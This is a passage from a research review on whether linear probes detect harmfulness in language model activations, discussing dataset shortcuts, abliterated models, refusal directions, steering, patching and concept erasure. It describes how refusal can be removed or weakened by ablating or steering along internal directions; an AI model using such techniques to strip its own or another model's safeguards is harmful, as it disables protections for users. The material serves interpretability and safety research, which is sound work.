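A fall like this could mean that the scores had shifted, which a new threshold would fix, or that harmful requests no longer scored above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold and not AUROC, but their figures show that the ranking got worse too. The first probe in the table flagged 29.5% of the harmful HarmBench requests and 15.4% of the harmless Dolly instructions. With those two rates, its AUROC on these datasets cannot be above 0.89, whatever the shape of the score distributions. If the scores are normal with equal variance, the AUROC is about 0.63. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the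 probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, a problem that moving the threshold would not fix.

The most likely explanation is that the probes could fit their training data without learning about harm. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe can separate the two by labeling questions as harmful. HarmBench consists mostly of instructions, so such a probe would label nearly all of it harmless, which is roughly what happened.

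Wang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in three ways. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences and don't use a language model. On familiar datasets these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. The datasets are therefore easy to tell apart by vocabulary, but the probes may not have relied on it, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

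Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt with innocent ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless. On Gemma-3-4B, a probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca did so for only 24.4% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer resembled AdvBench in form, the same probe classified 82.7% as harmless. The share rose from 20.6% to 96.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.4% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. The form of the prompts evidently had a large influence on the probes' classifications.

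Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

The result on cleaned prompts is weaker evidence about how well a probe ranks prompts than the result on HarmBench. A probe that flags three-quarters of the cleaned prompts has its threshold too low for them, but each original harmful prompt may still score higher than its cleaned version. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures are compatible with a probe that ranks nearly every pair correctly.

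Two of their comparisons count against using separability on standard datasets as a measure of safety. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to process the prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar datasets. Harmful content was also about as separable in base models, which have had no safety training, as in their chat versions. For Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy was 99.6% in the base model and 99.5% in the chat model, and both probes did badly on an unfamiliar dataset. If a measurement changes little with depth or safety training, it isn't much use for judging what safety training has achieved.

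### Separable before training

If a probe relies on features of the text, it should work even on a model that has barely been trained. This can be tested on Olmo 3 7B because its developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. Researchers computed difference-of-means directions at layer 15 for 39 checkpoints, from random weights to the finished chat model. The harmful prompts fell into seven categories, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations, with 1,000 training prompts in each. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca.

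On held-out prompts from the same datasets, AUROC was around 0.9 or higher even near the start of training, when the model could not have had a concept of harm. The method does not always produce such high scores this early. A direction for telling true statements about cities from false ones, computed the same way, started lower and improved as the model trained.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but it stayed near the ceiling for violence and privacy. A much better control compared harmful AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with the cleaned versions that Wang and colleagues had made, so the two classes had the same form and differed mainly in the harmful words. With these matched prompts, AUROC was close to chance when the model's weights were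 random and rose fairly steadily with training. When the researchers used the rephrased versions as the harmless class, high scores at early checkpoints returned because the two classes differed in form again.

The researchers also randomly swapped labels in the training data and recomputed the direction 20 times. The average AUROC was 0.512, as expected with random labels, but the spread between runs widened as the model trained, and single runs scored high or low by luck. In a well-organised activation space, a random split that happens to put slightly more harmful prompts on one side can produce a direction that points roughly towards harm, so a single run with random labels is a poor control.

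The researchers also used directions from six of the checkpoints to steer the finished chat model. Before steering, the model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints garbled its answers and didn't reliably control refusal even after rescaling. From about training step 100,000, the directions had modest but predictable effects. Directions from checkpoints after instruction training worked much better, and even slight steering towards harm raised refusals sharply. AUROC on the standard test was high throughout, so it was little help in predicting which directions would affect behaviour.

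Pushing activations towards harm sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, but pushing them away reduced refusals only modestly. The harm direction therefore seems to be one of several inputs to refusal.

Training reorganises a model's activation space, so a direction from an early checkpoint may not fit the finished model. Its failure to steer the finished model therefore does not show that it had no effect in the checkpoint it came from.

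### Separable without refusal

Abliterated models are copies of chat models with the refusal direction removed, which makes them a natural test of the sceptics' case. If harmful requests remain just as separable in them, separability can't be what makes a model refuse. Llorente-Saguer compared base, chat and abliterated versions of four small models. The probes used the highest value in each dimension across all the request's tokens, without a chat template. The table gives AUROC and the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

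| Model | AUROC: base | AUROC: chat | AUROC: abliterated | Caught: base | Caught: chat | Caught: abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 84% | 83% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 | 84% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 82% | 86% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 71% | 77% | 74% |

Llorente-Saguer puts the difference in AUROC between chat and abliterated versions at no more than 0.003. The figures for individual models include slightly larger gaps, up to 0.007 for Qwen2.5, but these are still tiny for an operation meant to stop a model refusing. Detection rates at a low false-positive rate vary more. Qwen2.5 lost 12 percentage points and Llama gained 4, although the confidence intervals for Qwen2.5's two versions overlap. On average, detection was about 4 points lower in the abliterated versions.

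The choice of method affected the results more than abliteration did. Across all 12 models, optimising the ranking directly instead of taking the difference of means barely changed the average AUROC but raised the share caught from 71% to 80%. In the four chat models, reading the template's last token instead of pooling over the plain request raised the share caught from 81% to 91%. Two research groups could therefore report separability results for the same model that differ more than the results for a model that refuses and one that doesn't.

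The two ways of reading activations also give different directions. Llorente-Saguer compared them in the chat models, with the template in place both times. One direction came from pooling over the request's tokens, and the other came from the template's last token, which is where the refusal direction comes from. At the same layer, the two directions were 73° apart on average, a cosine of about 0.3, so they overlap only a little. Each direction still ranked requests well on activations from the other method, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

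To test whether the directions were interchangeable, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 at the template's last token but changed by at most 0.02 with pooling. Neither direction can therefore be treated as the model's only representation of harm, and a large d′ along either one does not show that the model's refusals depend on it.

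This geometry also weakens the evidence from abliterated models. Abliteration removes a direction found at the template's last token. The probes in the table pooled over the request's tokens, where that direction is nearly absent, so removing it was unlikely to affect them much. The comparison shows that information about harm survives in the request's tokens when a model loses its refusal direction. It does not show whether the separation at the template's last token, which is closer to the decision to refuse, also survives.

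### How much signal the controls leave

Sceptics can show that standard datasets exaggerate how well models represent harm, but not that models fail to represent it at all. Llorente-Saguer trained probes only on AdvBench and Alpaca, with final punctuation removed, then tested them on new harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench against harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest. The probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.975, which they could not have done by reacting only to alarming words. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these AUROCs correspond to catching 71% and 67% of the harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate.

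Even this control doesn't rule out sentence form as a cue, because XSTest consists almost entirely of questions, while the harmful prompts are mostly instructions. XSTest should be harder than Alpaca's ordinary instructions, yet the same probes did slightly worse against Alpaca, with AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962. As expected, the AUROC of ShieldGemma, the dedicated safety classifier, dropped from about 0.99 against Alpaca to between 0.76 and 0.86 against XSTest. The probes may be better than ShieldGemma at recognising harm, but sentence form may also have helped them.

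Training data could plausibly explain why they succeeded when the probes that Wang and colleagues tested on HarmBench failed. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that separates them has to rely on something other than sentence form, and what it learns is more likely to carry over to the instructions in HarmBench. If so, the drop from 99.6% to 29.5% is due more to a badly trained probe than to the model lacking a representation of harm. Probe accuracy can therefore understate what a model represents as well as overstate it.

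The matched-prompt results for Olmo 3 7B are the clearest evidence of a real signal. AUROC started near chance and rose with training, as expected if the model gradually learned to represent harm and the probe detected that representation. Similar checks on fine-tuned models, using prompts of matched length or from new sources, test whether the signal persists when refusal weakens.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the chat models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly and made almost no mistakes on Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers concluded that the models understand harm and that the probes don't detect this understanding. But the test did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so a model could have scored well by reacting to alarming words, the same shortcut the researchers had found in the probes.

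## The case that safety depends on the link from recognising harm to refusing

A chat model can correctly label a request as harmful when asked, and still carry it out. This is possible if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps in the model's computation. On the third view of separability, safety depends on how reliably recognition leads to refusal, and a probe for harmful requests measures only recognition.

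### From a request to the first word of a refusal

When a user asks "How do I rob a bank?", attention collects information from "rob" and "bank" into the activation at the request's last token, which ends up on the harmful side of the harmfulness direction. The model then processes the template tokens that open its own turn, where its later layers convert the information about harm into a tendency to refuse. At the template's last token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If tokens that often open a refusal, such as "I", score higher than tokens that often open a compliant answer, such as "Here", the answer will probably begin with a refusal. The rest of the answer usually continues the refusal, because few texts that begin "I can't help with that" go on to explain how to rob a bank.

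A toy model shows what a probe misses. Let s be a request's score along the harmfulness direction, in units of the standard deviation within each class, and let the log odds of refusing be

R = a + k·s

where a is the model's default tendency and k is the strength of the link between recognition and refusal. Suppose harmless requests average a score of 0 and harmful ones a score of 8, so that d′ is 8. With a = −4 and k = 1, the model refuses a typical harmful request 98% of the time and a typical harmless one 2% of the time. If an attack cuts k to 0.25, it refuses the harmful request only 12% of the time, although d′ is still 8. Doubling the gap to 16 would then raise refusal to 50%. With k at zero, no gap would help.

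Developers need to know which step has failed, because the remedies differ. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests hidden in encoded text, notes that a model with a degraded representation of harm needs more or better safety data, whereas one that represents harm but doesn't act on it needs the link to refusal repaired. Developers can't tell these failures apart from refusal rates alone.

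### One refusal direction, then several

Much of this work starts from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who showed that a single direction could control refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and template token, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. They then tested these candidate directions and chose one whose ablation stopped the model from refusing. Adding the chosen direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

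This shows that the direction affects refusal, but not what it represents. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction computed from such requests could represent harm, refusal, or a mixture of both.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, proposed that models recognise harm and refuse it in separate stages. Their classifiers could tell malicious inputs from normal ones in a model's early layers, and they concluded that models learn this distinction in pretraining. On their account, safety training then links it to negative emotion in the middle layers and to words of rejection later on. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, describes a similar sequence for political censorship, in which a model detects a concept, routes it through a learned policy and generates an answer. Probes detected politically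 sensitive questions perfectly in all four models he examined, but they also distinguished food from technology perfectly.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 paper by Wollschläger and others, which found cones of such directions, each containing infinitely many. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of requests that lack necessary details. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it shouldn't. Arditi's direction is therefore an effective way to control refusal, but it is probably not the whole mechanism.

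### Changing the judgement of harm without causing a refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the refusal direction also represents harm. In versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they compared activations at the request's last token with those at the template's last token. They chose these positions because they had observed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the template tokens after the instruction are missing. The model has processed the whole request at both positions, so any difference in activations comes from the template tokens or from what the model computes there.

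They first found the centres of two clusters, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it answered. Then they checked which centre the model's mistakes lay closer to. At the request's last token, the activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful instructions that the model had answered lay closer to the refused harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it had refused lay closer to the answered harmless cluster. At the template's last token, the activations grouped by whether the model refused or answered. Of the token positions they tried, only the request's last token sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

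Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. If the model answers some harmful instructions because it has misjudged them as harmless by the template's last token, the clusters there might still represent harm. Ordinary steering can't settle whether they do, because adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction also makes the model refuse.

Zhao and colleagues separated a judgement of harm from a push towards refusal with the reply-inversion test, in which the two lead to opposite answers. The prompt contains the user's request, a question about whether it could cause harm, and an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical responses they describe.

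| The user wants to | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction can't simply promote agreeable words such as "Certainly", because it makes the model refuse when the prompt is an ordinary instruction. A change in the model's judgement of harm explains both the agreement and the refusal. The refusal direction made the model deny that a bomb could cause harm, so it seems to promote words of refusal regardless of what they mean in context.

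In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by eliciting refusal words directly. Without the two fixed options, they said, a model steered towards refusal may either decline or give an answer similar to "No". The test is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

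Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while the model's score on a test of moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). However, the starting rate was low, so there was little refusal to remove.

### What post-training changes

If recognition and refusal are separate, the post-training that turns a base model into a chat model could strengthen one without the other. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

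They measured recognition by fitting a linear probe to each update that an attention layer or MLP adds to the activation, and took the probe's AUROC. To measure refusal, they converted activations inside the model into logits, as if the model had to answer at that point. They then compared a set of refusal tokens, R, with a set of compliance tokens, C:

RES(h) = ln Σ e^(z_r) − ln Σ e^(z_c), with r in R and c in C

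Here z is a token's logit and RES stands for refusal evidence score. A token's probability is proportional to e^z, so RES is the natural log of the odds of a refusal token against a compliance token. A RES of 0 means even odds, and a RES of 2 means about 7 to 1. An update's "refusal writing" is the RES after the update minus the RES before it. Weng and colleagues averaged this over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so an update that pushes every prompt equally towards refusal counts as zero.

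When these differences are summed over all updates, the intermediate scores cancel. The starting scores also cancel, because the same template token supplies the starting activation for harmful and harmless prompts, so the sum equals the difference in final RES between them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MLP updates contributed 12.32 to this sum and the attention updates −0.05. The geometric mean odds of a refusal token were therefore about 200,000 times higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

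Across the 18 pairs, the probes' average AUROC did not systematically rise with post-training, for either attention or MLP updates. Refusal writing increased in all 18 pairs for MLPs and in 12 for attention. The MLPs also became more specific, promoting refusal tokens 4.20 times as much as comparable sets of unrelated tokens, up from 1.10 times before post-training. Their writing also shifted to later layers, with the last quarter contributing a median of 64% of the positive writing, up from 23%.

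These comparisons used a chat template for the post-trained models but not for the base models, so the input could explain part of the difference. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six pairs, using identical plain text and the same token position.

| Model | MLP refusal writing: base | MLP refusal writing: post-trained | Share in last quarter: base | Share in last quarter: post-trained |
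|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Refusal writing still increased in every pair, although only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B. The move to later layers remained in only two of the six pairs. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal writing was about half what it had been with the chat template, which fits Zhao and colleagues' observation that refusal depends heavily on the template tokens.

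The result for recognition is less certain. For the matched inputs, Weng and colleagues report refusal writing but not AUROC, and AUROC can stay the same while d′ grows. Post-training might therefore widen the gap between harmful and harmless requests, as Google assumes in its scanner for open models, without changing the probes' AUROC. Still, Llorente-Saguer also found harmful requests about as separable in base models as in chat models, including at a 1% false-positive rate.

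Post-training also seems to build most of the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-3 and compared it with the one in the chat version. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.155. Unrelated directions with similar statistics rarely exceed 0.07, while identical directions would have a cosine of 1. The base model's direction got no closer to the chat model's over the last stage of pretraining.

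### Cutting the link

Weng and colleagues tested whether recognising harm contributes to refusal by using activation patching on 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They copied attention updates from the run on each harmful prompt into the run on its harmless partner. In a second version, they also reset selected later MLP updates to their values from the original harmless run. If information about harm causes refusal through the MLPs, copying should produce refusals and resetting should prevent them.

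| Model | Harmless prompts refused: no change | Attention copied | Attention copied, MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The first three models behaved as predicted. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying attention had no effect on refusals, so there was nothing for the reset to undo.

To test whether resetting any later computation would cancel the effect, Weng and colleagues also reset attention updates at the same depths in the first three models, using held-out prompts. Resetting MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the shift in refusal evidence, whereas resetting attention removed at most 19% and increased the shift in two of the models. The exact choice of MLP layers mattered less. When they copied attention from harmful runs into harmless ones in Gemma-4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs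 blocked 74% of the shift, compared with 82% for the selected set. The evidence supports a link from recognition to refusal that runs through later MLPs in general rather than through a single component.

### Steering recognition and refusal separately

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to isolate the two steps in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified attention heads that seemed responsible for refusal and disabled them. Let D be the average difference between harmful and harmless activations in the intact model, and M the same difference with those heads disabled. Wu and colleagues fitted probes to obtain their two axes, which by their own approximation are

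recognition axis ≈ M

execution axis ≈ D − M

Recognition is thus the part of the difference that remains without the heads, and execution is the part the heads add. The cosine between the two axes was about −0.9 in early layers and close to the value for random directions in deep layers. Wu and colleagues interpret this as an early reflex that gives way to independence. The negative values may instead come from how the axes were constructed, since M is subtracted to get the execution axis. If D were half of M, the cosine would be −1 even without a reflex.

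Their steering results don't depend on that cosine. They wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, half asking for stories and half for instructions, and shifted the model's activations along the recognition axis.

| Model | Harmful interpretations before steering | Harmful interpretations after steering | Share of the latter that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
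| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

The paper's title fits Llama, which usually gave a dark answer with a warning instead of refusing. In Mistral and Qwen, stronger recognition nearly always led to refusal, as expected if the link from recognising harm to refusing were intact. Even Llama's link may not be broken, because a grim story isn't necessarily something a model should refuse to write.

Adding the execution axis to harmless Alpaca instructions raised refusals from 0% to 96% in Llama, but only to 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. The axis that Wu and colleagues found therefore strongly induces refusal in only one of the three models. With the selected heads disabled, pushing much harder along the recognition axis produced no refusals, which suggests that recognition depends on those heads to trigger refusal.

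Two directions can be causally linked even when their cosine is low, because a later layer can detect one direction and write along another. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The harmfulness direction was nearly perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanied a refusal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. Yet adding the harmfulness direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

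### How distinct are the two steps?

Kompella and Mahajan use the same model to explain why safety training often works less well outside English. The harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were very similar in the middle layers, with a cosine of about 0.90, so they conclude that the model's uneven refusals are not a failure to detect harm. Their figures are also consistent with the optimistic view, because weaker recognition could account for some of the weaker refusal. The distance between harmful and harmless activations was 37.4 in English but only 22 to 25 in the other languages, and probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

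*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct", because their directions have weak cosine similarity and transfer differently between attacks. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the two directions, found that they diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of this separation may come from reading the two directions at different tokens, because the cosine between them then partly reflects the difference between the positions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read the harmfulness direction at the request's last token, as Zhao and colleagues do. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token could explain the scores along the direction. The direction still carried other information. After a correction for the final token, models trained on the same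 data agreed about as closely on harmfulness scores (a correlation of 0.74) as on refusal scores (0.73 to 0.80).

Reblitz-Richardson found that activations near the template's last token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, although each activation contains thousands of numbers. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions in three of the models could have cosines of 0.4 to 0.5 by chance. The usual benchmark for random directions in thousands of dimensions, a cosine close to zero, is therefore misleading there. Fine-tuning can also shift activations at this position, so the refusal direction may itself move when refusal weakens.

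"Recognising harm" may also not mean the same thing in every model. Reblitz-Richardson copied larger and larger parts of the representation of moral content between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3. The effect on refusal stopped growing once he copied about as much as a single harm direction carries, while the effect on moral judgement kept growing. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content. A harm probe could therefore capture most of what matters for refusal in one model and miss much of it in another.

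Nearly all these experiments used open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and many used models of 7 to 9 billion. The experiments require access to activations, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. Reasoning models may also need a different account, because they write a chain of thought before answering. Weng and colleagues found that harm remained detectable throughout the reasoning of six Qwen models, while refusal writing stayed weak until the answer began. In Sarvam-30B, the effect of adding the harmfulness direction in a single pass disappeared before the output, and Kompella and Mahajan got refusals only by adding it again at every step. The link from recognising harm to refusing in such a model runs partly through the text it generates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B can also reason its way out of a refusal, according to Reblitz-Richardson. A probe that reads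 only the request may miss both kinds of change.

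## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a representation of harm by editing the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence of reliance only if a comparable edit elsewhere in the activations doesn't also change the behaviour. Steering tests whether altering the representation is enough to change behaviour, while ablation and concept erasure test whether the behaviour depends on it. Activation patching can test either. A representation may pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, steering activations towards the representation of harm can cause refusals in a model that normally refuses for some other reason.

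| Intervention | What it changes | Control | What an effect suggests | What may explain no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a chosen amount of one direction | Equal pushes along random directions | The direction can change behaviour | Push too small, or wrong layer |
| Ablation | Removes the component along one direction | Removing other directions of similar size | Behaviour depends on something along it | Copies of the information elsewhere |
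| Concept erasure | Removes all that a linear probe could use | Erasing as many random directions, then giving the labels back | Behaviour depends on the property or a close correlate | Nonlinear traces, or later recovery |
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from another input | Copying a random part of the same size | The difference between the inputs acts through that place | The model reads it earlier, later or elsewhere |

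### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical properties BERT, an early language model, uses to predict a word. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear probe for a property and removes the directions the probe relies on. It repeats this on what remains until no new probe does appreciably better than guessing the most common label. If BERT then predicts words less accurately, it was probably using the property.

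Accuracy could also fall just because the activations have lost many dimensions, so Elazar and colleagues compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. They also added the erased labels back and retrained the final step to use them. If accuracy recovers, losing the property can explain the drop.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Word prediction: intact | After random removal | After erasure |
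|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could locate the start of a phrase fairly well, yet erasing that information did not harm word prediction, while erasing the part of speech harmed it a lot. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and removing dimensions at random did almost as much damage. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). With so few properties, though, only a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more would have reached significance.

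The null result for phrases also depends on the task. In the table, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When that word was hidden, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for random removal. Erasing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4.

The choice of erasure method matters even more. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran three of the erasures in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, and INLP did less damage than its random control in two of them. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label, computed from the class averages. Erasing the part of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original study and 21 in the rerun, but only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, a method by Belrose and others.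 Both of the newer methods did more damage than their random controls for all three properties. BERT does seem to use the part of speech, but much of the damage in the original study came from INLP removing other information.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for erasing a property from a linear probe's reach in one step. As *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains, the erasure is complete when the edited activation h′ has no covariance with the label z:

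Cov(h′, z) = 0

Many edits satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that distorts the activations least. With only two labels, such as harmful and harmless, zero covariance means that the two classes have the same average activation, so d′ is zero along every direction. Ablating the difference-of-means direction also makes the averages equal, so it is already a form of concept erasure, but only at the layer and token where the researcher applies it, and only for the kind of requests used to compute the averages.

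Later layers can undo such an edit. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Those layers may have recovered the information from nonlinear traces, which linear erasure doesn't remove. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the property at every layer, from first to last. INLP can't do this because it also damages other information, and the model's output becomes gibberish.

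### Decodable but unused, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what the model uses. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes activations for each patch, much as a language model does for each token. An additional token, called CLS, collects information from the whole image and supplies the answer. Huang and Chang trained the network on images of one to ten black shapes until it counted perfectly, then fitted probes at each layer to read the count.

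The patching test used an image with two objects and a copy with one object removed. The network was run on both, and a token's activation from one run was copied into the same layer of the other to see whether the predicted count changed.

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low but rising | Yes |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | No |
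| CLS | Middle | About 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Above 90% | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying the object's token from the two-object image into the one-object image made the network count two objects, and the reverse copy made it count one. This is surprising because the object was in both images, so copying its token should have changed nothing if the token represented only that object. Huang and Chang found the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

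But "used but barely decodable" may overstate the mismatch. The probes had to pick the exact count from ten options, while the patch only had to change the answer from one to two. Copying an object's token from an image of three objects raised the count from one to two but never to three, so the token seems to carry a rough count, which would score badly on an exact test. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe with that little data can fit almost any labels, so the probes may have missed a pattern they would have found with more images.

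The opposite mismatch, in which information is decodable but unused, is partly a consequence of the network's design. No later computation uses the object tokens' last-layer activations, so they can't affect the answer, however clearly they encode the count. In chat models, the last-layer activation at the request's last token likewise serves only to predict the next template token, which the software has already supplied. Even if a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly at that point, the answer could not depend on that activation.

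### Splitting a probe into features

A probe's direction usually combines several features of the text, and a model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues decomposed a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual statements with the wrong choice of "True" or "False". At layer 20, just before the answer, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

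To split the probe, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, measured by the size of w·d_i. They also ranked them by influence on the model, measured by the gradient of the gap between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to f_i, averaged over the statements. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

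Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each f_i d_i from the activation. One set contained features that ranked high on both lists. Another was chosen with a learned mask, which selects the features that contribute most to the probe's score based on both their strengths and their directions.

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
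|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score over three times as much as removing the features high on both rankings, but it flipped half as many of the model's answers. It was also the larger edit, taking away 13.9% of the activation's length against 5.7% for the others, so edit size doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it.

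The paper's title claims more than these results show. Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something along it. The learned mask, which Tiwari and colleagues built from the probe's score without looking at the model's answers, flipped almost as many, and it also moved the score the most. The probe's weights alone did not identify the important features. The advantage of the features high on both rankings also shrank when Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, features high on both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe.

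In a run with 800 statements, removing the features flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model said "False" more often but did not answer more truthfully. An experiment on harm could go wrong in the same way if an edit made a model refuse everything and the researchers tested only harmful requests.

### Testing harm directions

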